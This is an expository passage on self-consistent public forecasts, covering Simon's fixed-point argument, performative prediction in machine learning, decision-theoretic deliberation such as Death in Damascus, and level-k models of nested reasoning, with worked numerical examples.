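A contrary electorate gives a candidate 45% of the vote if the forecast is 50% or more, and 55% otherwise. No forecast can match the result, because the only possible results are 45% and 55%, and forecasting either one produces the other.

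Suppose the newspaper starts at 51% in each case, and keeps replacing its forecast with the result that the forecast would produce:

| Electorate | Start | 1st correction | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bandwagon** | 51.0% | 55.3% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 57.1% |
| **Underdog** | 51.0% | 48.8% | 51.4% | 48.3% | 52.1% |
| **Contrary** | 51.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |

With the bandwagon voters, each correction cuts the distance to the consistent forecast by 70%. With the underdog voters, each correction overshoots the consistent forecast and increases the distance by 20%. After 22 corrections, the newspaper would alternate between forecasts of 100% and 0%, even though a forecast of 50% would have been accurate.

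The newspaper could reach an accurate forecast in the underdog case by moving only halfway towards the predicted result each time. Its forecast would go from 51% to 49.9% and then to 50.01%. This doesn't work with the contrary electorate, which is a voting version of the counterpredictive box. The best the newspaper can do there is print 50% and miss by five points.

Repeated correction can also fail when the public does the predicting. Rupprecht and Vural (2016), in *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms*, simulated 5,000 foragers that tried to predict where food would be once all the others had moved and eaten. The foragers recalculated their paths repeatedly, each time allowing for the paths they had just calculated. The calculations never settled exactly, and successive answers differed more the further ahead the foragers looked.

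### Do real voters react smoothly?

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have treated voting as continuous. A voter either switches or doesn't, so *f* changes in jumps and Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish what is possible in society, and thought the proof redundant, since everyone knew that published election forecasts had sometimes come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) makes a different objection, that the proof depends mainly on an assumption about how society works rather than on mathematics.

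Simon published a reply to his critics that year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). The dispute resumed when the cosmologist John Barrow repeated the continuity objection in his book *Impossibility*. The economist Steven Durlauf reviewed the book in *Taking it to the limits* (Times Higher Education, 1998) and wrote that Barrow had missed the point. Simon wanted to show that a poll can logically be both published and accurate, and one consistent example is enough for that. Barrow answered in a letter that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

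Barrow is right about the theorem, and Durlauf is right about what Simon needed. But for a practical forecaster, the size of the jumps in the result matters more than whether there are any. If a million voters each switch at a slightly different forecast, the result moves one vote at a time, and some forecast will miss by at most one vote, an error too small for any pollster to notice.

The objection is strong when many voters switch at the same number. Suppose a small party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament, and supporters of a larger ally lend it their votes only if the forecast puts it below 5%. A forecast of 4% might then produce a result of 6%, and a forecast of 6% a result of 4%. But if the vote jumps only upwards as the forecast rises, a consistent forecast still exists. The line in Simon's square starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump cannot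 take it from above to below, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

The contrary electorate becomes predictable if its members differ slightly in their tipping points. If these are spread evenly between 49% and 51%, the candidate's share falls smoothly from 55% to 45% as the forecast rises through that range, and a forecast of 50% comes true. *Fixed points and free will* applies the same approach to a single agent who hears a forecast of its own action. If the agent chooses at random, with probabilities that vary continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some forecast of those probabilities remains correct after the agent hears it. Randomness alone doesn't guarantee this, because the agent could still switch abruptly from one set of odds to another.

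*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel, who concluded in 1995 that the theorem rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a different problem in a model of trade under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

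### What the forecaster has to know

To solve *f*(*p*) = *p*, the forecaster has to know *f*, which depends on how many people believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, regards this requirement as the weak point of the 1954 results. Every level of belief has its own consistent forecast, so a correct forecast can exist without anyone being able to find it.

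Suppose that in the bandwagon electorate only half as many voters react to the poll as the newspaper assumed, so the true rule is 0.4 + 0.15*p*. The newspaper prints 57.1%, expecting its candidate to win, but the candidate gets 48.6% and loses. The consistent forecast would have been 47.1%.

Correct public forecasts are easier to make in Palacio-Vera's own model because people in it revise their expectations after each error. The model contains "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Drivers choosing a road are hermits, since each wants the road that the others avoid. With enough hermits in the group, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. But because this result depends on people learning from repeated errors, it applies much better to a daily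 commute than to an election held once.

In 1961, John Muth built on the 1954 proofs when he proposed rational expectations, the assumption that people's forecasts are correct on average given the behaviour those forecasts cause. In effect, he assumed that the public had already found the consistent forecast for itself. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, Modigliani and Simon, whose proofs Muth had built on, both disliked the idea.

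### When several forecasts are consistent

Now let *p* be the published probability that a bank will fail, and suppose that depositors are trackers. If they hear that failure is unlikely they leave their money where it is, and if they hear that it is likely they rush to withdraw it. A simple rule with this shape is

*f*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

This has three consistent forecasts: 0%, 50% and 100%. The 50% forecast is unstable, because a forecast of 51% produces a 51.5% chance of failure, and repeated corrections raise the forecast to 100%. Forecasts that start below 50% fall to 0% in the same way.

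A forecaster whom everyone believes therefore decides whether the bank survives. Either "the bank is safe" or "the bank will fail" would prove correct if published, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term self-fulfilling prophecy for cases like this. He defined it as an initially false account of a situation that leads to behaviour that makes it true, a definition quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024). A self-defeating prophecy prevents what it predicts.

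Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than self-consistency. The newspaper's forecast of 57.1% is self-consistent but not self-fulfilling in his sense, because the poll only strengthens support that the candidate already had. A forecast that a healthy bank will fail is also self-fulfilling, because the bank would have survived without it. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone in the group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even where a correct private one isn't, so the obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility.

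Expectations can be self-fulfilling even without a forecaster. In the 1980s economists studied "sunspot" equilibria, in which people coordinate on one of several consistent expectations because of a signal unrelated to the economy. For example, if every depositor believed that banks fail in years with many sunspots, they would all withdraw their money in those years and the banks would fail.

Paying the forecaster for accuracy doesn't remove this power. If the penalty is the squared error, the forecaster loses (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the forecaster would do best by reporting the true probability if forecasts had no effect on events. But the average penalty for a consistent forecast *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The forecaster therefore does better by publishing 0% or 100% than 50%,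 but has no financial reason to prefer 0%, even though the bank survives after a forecast of 0% and fails after one of 100%.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers procedures that remove the forecaster's preference among consistent forecasts. At each step, the forecaster treats the probability of failure as fixed, picks the best forecast for it, then works out how the public would react. If the process settles, the resulting forecast is honest, but which consistent forecast it reaches depends on the starting point. The proposal is partly meant for AI systems, because a model that doesn't choose among consistent forecasts to serve a goal could be safer. This improves on a forecaster with a motive, but whether depositors keep their savings can still depend on whether the calculation began at 40% or 60%.

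### Performative prediction

In machine learning, a program fits a predictive model to data and then uses it on new cases. The standard theory assumed that the model does not affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). One of their examples is a bank that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

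Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using the model. Write *L*(θ, *D*) for the model's average loss, a measure of error, on data drawn from *D*. There are then two ways for a model to be good:

- A **stable point** θ_S has the lowest loss on the data it produces: *L*(θ_S, *D*(θ_S)) ≤ *L*(θ, *D*(θ_S)) for every θ.
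- An **optimal point** θ_O has the lowest loss when each model faces its own data: *L*(θ_O, *D*(θ_O)) ≤ *L*(θ, *D*(θ)) for every θ.

A stable point is the counterpart of a self-consistent forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data collected after the model is deployed never give a reason to change it, even if a very different model would do better. An optimal point corresponds to the first player's best action in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to an action and the other responds after seeing it.

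In the election, a consistent forecast has no error, so no other forecast can beat it. Stable and optimal forecasts can differ when the outcome remains uncertain. With suitable numbers, Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin reduces to the bandwagon equation. Suppose a risky borrower defaults with probability 0.4 + 0.3*p* when the bank announces a risk of *p*. The stable forecast is 57.1%, but the forecast with the lowest average squared error is 62.5%. The borrower then defaults with probability 58.75%, so the bank overstates the risk by nearly four points but slightly lowers its average squared error, from 0.2449 to 0.2438. The error falls because the higher interest rate moves the probability of default further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

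*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes the same two pressures on a forecaster, to be accurate and to make the outcome predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call them learning and steering. A company that judges its model only by its errors after deployment can't tell which of the two it is rewarding.

In practice, companies cope with changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the data that the last version produced. This is the newspaper's repeated correction in another form. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point if

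ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, so when γ is large, a shift in the data moves the best parameters less. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data shift by one unit. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

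For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The bandwagon electorate meets this condition with a sensitivity of 0.3. The underdog electorate's sensitivity of 1.2 is too high, which is why the newspaper's corrections moved its forecast away from 50%.

If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may not converge. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is a straight line in the parameter θ, which lies between −1 and 1, so the best choice is always at one end. Retraining sets θ to −1, the data shift slightly to the other side of zero, and the next retraining sets θ to 1. This cycle continues forever, however small the shift, because a straight line has no curvature to keep the best θ near the middle.

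Stable points can still be good enough. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is strongly convex and changes at a limited rate as the data move, every stable point lies within a distance proportional to ε of every optimal one. This guarantees little when the public reacts strongly. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable models can be far from optimal, and they give conditions under which an algorithm can look for the optimal point directly.

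*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) returns to the problem that Aubert raised and obtains calibrated forecasts without assuming that people react smoothly. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. The contrary electorate shows why this is easier than being right each time. If the newspaper tosses a coin to choose between forecasting 49.9% and 50%, the candidate gets 55% or 45%. Each forecast is wrong by about five points, but over many elections the average result is 50%, which is about what the newspaper forecast.

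The same work proves that a forecaster can meet a very demanding standard of calibration while having the highest possible loss. For example, a forecaster who always gives fragile banks a 50% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated, because half of them then fail, but no other forecast has a larger average squared error. Calibration is therefore a poor test of whether a forecast was a good one to publish.

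Work from 2026 is more concerned with what a forecaster can learn from data that the forecasts have already affected. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose predictions influence both its existing users and people who might join later. In the worst case, existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the data but fails on everyone else. They prove limits on how large this difference in accuracy can be, and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also find that retraining on the distorted data can tighten these limits.

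Most of these results apply when the forecaster already knows the reaction to a forecast or can observe it repeatedly. For forecasters who can do neither, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers a grid that sorts predictive models by how strongly they can change their surroundings and how much harm the change could do. A weather app and a bank's credit model would fall in very different parts of the grid, even if their error rates were identical.

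## Predicting one's own choice while still making it

Unlike a pollster, who publishes a forecast that voters react to, Holmes reacts to his own forecast, so predicting his choice may change it.

Some philosophers doubt that a person can predict his own choice while he is still making it. They think that deciding on an action and predicting it are different attitudes, and that nobody can take both towards the same action at the same time. Their objection doesn't depend on the calculation taking too long, or on a contrary agent being able to defy the prediction.

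*Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting an action and deciding on it with a volunteer who lets neuroscientists put a chip in his brain. They tell him they will use it to make him go for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts that he will go for a walk, but he has not decided to. A decision also gives a person a view of his own future, but that view rests on reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

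### What the thesis rules out

Isaac Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that deliberating about a choice crowds out predicting it. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates a weak version of this view from a strong one. On the weak version, people who are choosing among options don't give any option a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong version, which Levi shares with Wolfgang Spohn, they don't give the options any probabilities. Levi applies this only to the choice at hand, and accepts that people can forecast their own choices next week as they would forecast someone else's.

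*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the related claim that even an observer with full information can't always predict what a free agent will do. The box with two lights already supports that claim. The strong thesis is more surprising because it applies to a diner who is choosing between red and white wine and isn't trying to defy anyone.

It also reaches well beyond the diner's own actions. Let *A* be the event that Holmes goes to Dover and *E* the event that Moriarty does. By the rules of probability,

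P(*A*) = [P(*E*) − P(*E* | not *A*)] / [P(*E* | *A*) − P(*E* | not *A*)]

Suppose Holmes thinks that Moriarty has a 90% chance of being at Dover if Holmes goes there and a 20% chance if he doesn't. If Holmes also puts the overall chance of finding Moriarty at Dover at 55%, he must put the chance of going there himself at 50%. So if he isn't allowed to forecast his own choice, he can't make unconditional forecasts of any opponent whose actions are correlated with it either.

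Levi accepts consequences of this kind and concludes that Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor acts on a forecast of someone's choice, is not a proper decision problem. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, counts them against the thesis. If his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday instead of Italy, then according to the thesis he must have no view of how likely she is to worry until he has chosen.

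The weak thesis also conflicts with game theorists' frequent assumption that all the players know that they are all rational. A player who knows that he is rational, and can work out which actions are irrational, knows that he won't take those actions, and the weak thesis rules out such knowledge. Rabinowicz suggests that for most one-off games each player need only believe that the others are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on. He is less sure how to rescue results that require every player to assign a probability to every combination of the players' actions, including that player's own.

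### Bets on one's own actions

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. It is usually measured by looking at bets. If a bet pays 200 if it rains, and someone would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 90, his betting rate for rain is 90/200, so his credence is 45%.

Spohn argued in 1977 that people have no betting rates for their own actions. Suppose our diner prefers white wine, but would order red for a gain of more than 4. A bet on red that costs 10 and pays 15 would gain him 5, so he buys it and orders red. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but it would gain him only 2, so he refuses. His decisions depend on the gain and not on the ratio, so we can't infer from them how likely he thought he was to order red.

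Rabinowicz points out that this assumes the diner is certain to order red once he has bought the bet, which is the kind of certainty the weak thesis rules out. But a milder version of the argument still holds. If the offer merely makes the diner think he will probably take the bet and order red, it has already changed the probability it was supposed to measure.

Rabinowicz accepts this but denies that the strong thesis follows. Bets can't measure the diner's credence, but the diner may still have one. Hájek gives the same answer with a clearer example. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if someone offered him a million dollars to do so, he would probably lie awake. Nobody would infer that he had no opinion before the offer. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, likewise objects that Levi's arguments rely on a flawed account of how to measure belief.

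Rabinowicz also describes a bet that wouldn't influence the choice. The diner agrees to a bet on red at a price of 90 and a prize of 200, without any idea whether he will have to buy it or sell it. This gives him no extra reason to order red or to avoid it. If he judges the agreement by the worse of the two possibilities, he will accept it only if his credence is exactly 45%. The bet therefore connects the credence to something the diner would do, though Rabinowicz admits that it would rarely work in practice, because any hint about which side he will be on would give him an extra reason to order red or avoid it.

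### Options that a forecast rules out

Levi's own argument also starts from bets. Suppose an agent prefers option *a* to option *b* and can buy a bet that he will choose *a*. Since he can buy the bet and choose *a* as a package, he should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize. His betting rate for *a* is therefore 1. If betting rates are credences, he is certain he will choose *a*.

For Levi, an option is available only if the agent thinks he might take it, so *b* is no longer available. Only the best option is left, so principles of rational choice, which are meant to separate better options from worse ones, have no use. Levi avoids this by refusing to assign probabilities to the options.

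Rabinowicz replies that willingness to accept a package doesn't imply willingness to accept each part. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, an agent who doubts that he will choose *a* may be wary of a bet that could lose him money but can't gain him any.

Levi answered that an agent who controls both parts can choose them together, so there is no room for doubt. An agent who lacks that control is predicting rather than deliberating. This is a fair defence of the betting rate, but it weakens the case against credences. If the rate is 1 only because the agent can make the bet come true, it measures his control over the outcome, not how confident he was beforehand. Levi also says that a betting rate in this setting does not measure a degree of belief.

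Hájek's reply concerns the later steps. An agent who is certain she will choose rationally may not yet know which option is rational, and she deliberates to find out. And someone who is certain she will order red wine can still order white. Levi's notion of availability depends on what the agent believes, while Hájek's depends on what she can do. Hájek's suits ordinary choices better, since under Levi's people would lose options just by knowing themselves well.

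### Whether such credences have any use

By 2007 Levi was calling credences about one's current options "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, without claiming that they are incoherent. Spohn had similarly said that people choose the action they like best, regardless of how probable it is.

Rabinowicz answers that a credence about one's own choice can be useless without being harmful. If the diner thought this morning, with good grounds, that he had a 70% chance of ordering red, opening the menu gives him no reason to forget it. The credence might even save him effort, because he needn't study the dishes he is very unlikely to order. Hájek adds that on Levi's view credences vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends, without new evidence to explain either change.

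The philosopher Huw Price has argued that there is no such evidence from the deliberator's own point of view. Hájek replies that a deliberator has more evidence than anyone else. She knows how she chose before, as an onlooker might, but she can also feel a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. He draws on Joyce's idea that a person's will produces evidence that overrides whatever others know about her. Price later suggested that a deliberator does have credences about her own choice, but that they are muted and so don't guide it. Hájek welcomes this as a retreat from Price's earlier position.

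Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes the thesis as a claim about what a deliberator may take into account. That claim is plausible for the diner, since the fact that he usually orders red is no reason to order it tonight. It is much less plausible when somebody else has acted on a forecast of his choice.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, though versions of the story go back at least to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

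Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book, written weeks earlier on the basis of very reliable predictions. Suppose the predictions are right 99% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Let *p* be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. The chance that Death is waiting there is then

*q* = 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) = 0.01 + 0.98*p*

Let survival be worth 1, death 0, and let the journey to Aleppo cost 0.1. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would bring about, and holds fixed whatever the action can't influence. The appointment book is already written, so the man uses the same *q* to evaluate both cities:

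Aleppo: (1 − *q*) − 0.1 = 0.89 − 0.98*p*
Damascus: *q* = 0.01 + 0.98*p*

If he is 90% sure that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.008 and Damascus 0.892, so he should stay. If that lowers his credence to 10%, Aleppo is worth 0.792 and Damascus 0.108, so he should go. The more he expects to choose a city, the worse it looks. The two are equally good when 0.89 − 0.98*p* = 0.01 + 0.98*p*, which gives *p* = 0.88/1.96, or about 0.449, and makes each worth 0.45.

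The 0.45 measures how well he would do in a given city if Death's location didn't depend on his choice. His chance of survival is 1% wherever he goes. Under evidential decision theory, he instead values each city by how good the news would be if he learned that he was going there. Aleppo is then worth 0.01 − 0.1, or −0.09, and Damascus is worth 0.01, so he should stay in Damascus and avoid the journey. This calculation doesn't use *p*. Rabinowicz notes that evidential decision theory needs only conditional forecasts, although Richard Jeffrey's original version also gave unconditional probabilities to actions.

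Whether the man needs to predict himself depends partly on how he evaluates his options. If he asks what his action would cause, he needs an unconditional forecast of what Death will do, and that implies a forecast of what he himself will do. Levi and Spohn would have to deny him both forecasts. A causal decision theorist then couldn't say where the man should go, which is a serious drawback for a thesis that began with doubts about bets.

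The loop also depends on how accurately Death predicts. With the same travel cost, if Death were right at most 55% of the time, Damascus would be at least as good as Aleppo whatever the man expected to do. At 60% accuracy, the two cities are equally good when *p* = 0.25.

A choice is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives once the agent is sure he will make it. Neither city is ratifiable when the prediction is 99% accurate. If the man is sure he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth −0.09 and Damascus 0.99. If he is sure he will go to Damascus, Damascus is worth 0.01 and Aleppo 0.89. Joyce (2009) considers two rules against choices that a person knows he will regret as soon as he makes them. The strong rule forbids all such choices, which would leave the man no rational choice. The weak rule forbids them only if he has an alternative he wouldn't regret, so it permits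 both cities here.

### Deliberation step by step

In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), Brian Skyrms treated this wavering as a process that can be calculated. The agent repeats the following steps:

1. Start with a credence for each option.
2. Use these credences to work out how likely the relevant states of the world are, such as Death being in Aleppo.
3. Calculate the expected payoff of each option.
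4. Raise the credence of options that are better than the current average, and lower that of the others.
5. Go back to the second step with the new credences, and stop when they no longer change.

Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, calls the result an equilibrium of the deliberation. The man reaches his when he is about 44.9% confident that he will go to Aleppo. Whether he gets there depends on how strongly he reacts. Suppose that in each round he changes *p* by *k* times the difference in value between Aleppo and Damascus, which is 0.88 − 1.96*p*. Starting from 90%, his credence in Aleppo goes as follows:

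| How he revises | Start | 1st revision | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small steps (*k* = 0.25)** | 90.0% | 67.9% | 56.6% | 50.9% | 47.9% |
| **Larger steps (*k* = 0.75)** | 90.0% | 23.7% | 54.9% | 40.2% | 47.1% |
| **Certain of the better city each time** | 90.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Each round multiplies his distance from the equilibrium by 1 − 1.96*k*. He approaches it steadily if *k* is below about 0.51, overshoots it by less each time if *k* is between 0.51 and 1.02, and never settles if *k* is higher. The newspaper facing underdog voters had the same problem, and the remedy there was also to move only part of the way. Armendt notes that the man is guaranteed to reach equilibrium if he adjusts his credence continuously, and that he will also reach it in separate steps if he reacts less and less strongly over time. With more than two options, a stable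 equilibrium may not exist.

The equilibrium is stable because expecting to choose a city makes it less attractive. If we replace Death with a friend who predicts the man equally well and whom he wants to meet, expecting to choose a city makes it more attractive. The cities are then equally good when *p* is about 0.551. As with the bank's depositors, the result depends on the starting point. He ends up certain of Aleppo if he starts above 0.551 and certain of Damascus if he starts below it, and both choices are ratifiable.

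This feedback can arise without a predictor. In Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. At first Mary thinks she is unlikely to shoot, so she infers that she probably doesn't have the lesion and would probably hit him. That makes shooting look worthwhile. But once she expects to shoot, she has reason to think she would miss.

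Egan thinks it's obvious that Mary shouldn't shoot, and objects to causal decision theory because it implies that she should. Armendt replies that Egan has followed only one step of her deliberation. If Mary now expects not to shoot, she probably lacks the lesion, and shooting looks good again. At equilibrium she thinks she has an even chance of hitting, and both options are worth 0.

According to Hájek, Skyrms used the procedure to connect decision theory with game theory by showing that various kinds of game-theoretic equilibrium correspond to stable points of deliberation. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, develops a related theory and explores the link. The link holds only under certain conditions, as the case of the man in Damascus shows. If Death were an ordinary player who wanted only to catch him, the Nash equilibrium would have the man go to Aleppo half the time, since at any other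 odds Death would wait in the likelier city. The man's deliberation stops at 44.9% because he is adjusting his beliefs to the evidence, not trying to make himself unpredictable to Death.

### Indifference is not a choice

At equilibrium the man values both cities at 0.45, so he has no reason to prefer either. He has used the procedure to settle how likely he thinks he is to go to Aleppo, but he still has to decide where to be tomorrow.

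Joyce and Armendt both say that the man should just pick, as he would between two equally good wines. The comparison is imperfect because picking one wine doesn't make the other look better. If the man picks Aleppo and notices that he has, he becomes nearly certain that Death is there, and Damascus looks far better. He can then carry out his choice only by acting before he reconsiders, or by ignoring what he now believes about Death. Armendt concedes that the man will have grounds for regret whatever he does, but doesn't think this makes the choice irrational.

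Arntzenius is less tolerant, and holds that a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. His solution, as Armendt explains it, is to treat the final state of belief as the decision itself. On this view, a man who acts with a credence of 44.9% in Aleppo and 55.1% in Damascus performs a mixture of the two with those probabilities. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases this relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected payoffs, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach. Also, if Death can foresee where the man will end up 99% of the time, calling his action a mixture doesn't make it harder to predict. A coin toss that Death couldn't foresee would help the man, but it would change the problem by giving him a new option.

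They also disagree about whether the man has to reach equilibrium before he acts. Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium already, and that the step-by-step process only helps us see that an equilibrium exists. Joyce thinks a person should use all the freely available relevant information before choosing, and that each round of deliberation provides more of it. Armendt thinks causal decision theory gives correct advice at every stage, based on what the man believes at that stage, so he can act on those beliefs if he has to stop early. Armendt's view is more realistic, since deliberation takes time and few people could calculate the equilibrium of a complicated problem, but it makes the advice depend on when the man stops. In the table above, a man who takes larger steps should stay in Damascus if he stops at the start or after the second revision, and leave for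 Aleppo if he stops after the first or third.

Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which reaching equilibrium is the worst thing the man could do. Death predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure where he is going. He has a 40% chance of survival if he commits himself to either city, and none if he deliberates until they look equally good. It seems that he should commit himself, but neither city is ratifiable, because as soon as he is sure of one he will think the other is better. Schwarz argues that decision theory needs to offer some guidance for problems without an equilibrium, but isn't sure what it should be.

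## Nested models: what I think you think I will do

The man in Damascus faces predictions that Death wrote down weeks earlier. But Moriarty is still deciding while Holmes tries to predict him, so Holmes's model of Moriarty has to contain Moriarty's model of Holmes, which contains another model of Moriarty, and so on. Holmes can stop after some number of levels and accept a crude model at the last one, or he can look for a way to describe the whole infinite series at once.

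### Cutting off the stack

Level-k theory cuts off the regress of nested predictions. A level-0 player doesn't model anyone and chooses at random, out of habit, or by picking whatever option stands out. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, and a level-2 player to level-1 players. In general, a level-k player assumes everyone else reasons exactly one step less.

The standard example is a guessing game. Each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If level-0 players guess at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33.3, and so guesses 22.2. A level-3 player guesses 14.8, a level-4 player 9.9, and a level-k player

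50 × (2/3)^k

The guesses approach 0 without reaching it. Everyone guessing 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, because 0 is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself.

Cutting off the stack also gets round the time argument against exact self-simulation, because a level-k player replays a shallower player's decision instead of its own. If each replay takes *c* steps to set up, the number of steps needed at level *k* is

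*T*ₖ = *T*ₖ₋₁ + *c*

and a level-5 player needs only 5*c* more steps than a level-0 player.

The drawback is that no level-k player has a model of anyone who reasons as far as it does. Suppose everyone in the group is a level-2 player. They all expect an average of 33.3 and guess 22.2, so the average is 22.2 and the winning number is 14.8. They have all underestimated each other by one step, and the same would happen at any other level. A player can also reason too far ahead of the others. A level-10 player in a group of level-1 players guesses 0.9 when the winning number is about 22. A level-k player is right only if the others reason exactly one step less than it does.

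The depth at which a player cuts off the stack matters more in some games than in others. In the guessing game, level-10 and level-11 players guess 0.87 and 0.58, so one more step makes little difference. In matching pennies, the best responses form a cycle, so two more steps reverse a player's choice at any depth.

### How many steps people take

Rosemarie Nagel tested the guessing game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), with groups of 15 to 18 people playing for money. In the first round of the two-thirds version, the average guess was about 37 and the median 33. Many guesses were close to 50, 33 or 22, the guesses of level-0, level-1 and level-2 players. Two-thirds of 37 is about 24, so a level-2 player would have done well and someone who played the equilibrium would have lost. When the target was half the average, the average guess fell to about 27 and the median to 17. Guesses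 also fell in later rounds as people learned from the results.

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game in which the steps are easier to see. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Someone who isn't thinking about the other player would obviously ask for 20, so 19 is the level-1 request, 18 the level-2 request, and so on. The best response to 11 is 20, so the steps run in a circle and no pair of definite requests is an equilibrium.

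The equilibrium is a mixed strategy that makes every request in use worth 20 on average. For example, asking for 19 pays 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5%. Repeating the calculation gives the rest of the equilibrium column, next to what 108 students in Tel Aviv did:

| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 0 | 5% | 6% |
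| **19** | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| **18** | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| **17** | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| **16** | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| **15** | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| **14 or less** | 6 or more | 0% | 13% |

Nearly three-quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium. Asking for 17 paid best against this group, with an average of 23 shekels. The students who took three steps therefore predicted the others well, even though their reasoning implied that everyone else would ask for 18.

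In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (2004), Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong relaxed the odd assumption that each player believes everyone else is at the same level. In their model, a level-*k* player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution, e^(−τ)τ^k/*k*!, where τ is the average number of steps of reasoning. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits the results of many games.

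With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 level-1 players for every level-0 player. In the guessing game, a level-2 player therefore expects an average of (50 + 1.5 × 33.3)/2.5, or 40, and guesses 26.7. The other guesses follow in the same way:

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| **1** | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
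| **2** | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| **3** | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| **4** | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Deeper players' guesses level off at about 22.3 instead of falling to 0, because they allow for the shallow players in the group. The model predicts an overall average of about 33.5, not far from Nagel's 37.

These experiments measure how many steps of reasoning people use, which may be fewer than they are capable of. Someone who guesses 22 might be unable to think any further, or might understand the equilibrium but doubt that the others do. The cognitive hierarchy model also shares the main limitation of level-k theory, since even its deepest players assume that everyone else reasons fewer steps than they do.

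### Planning with nested models

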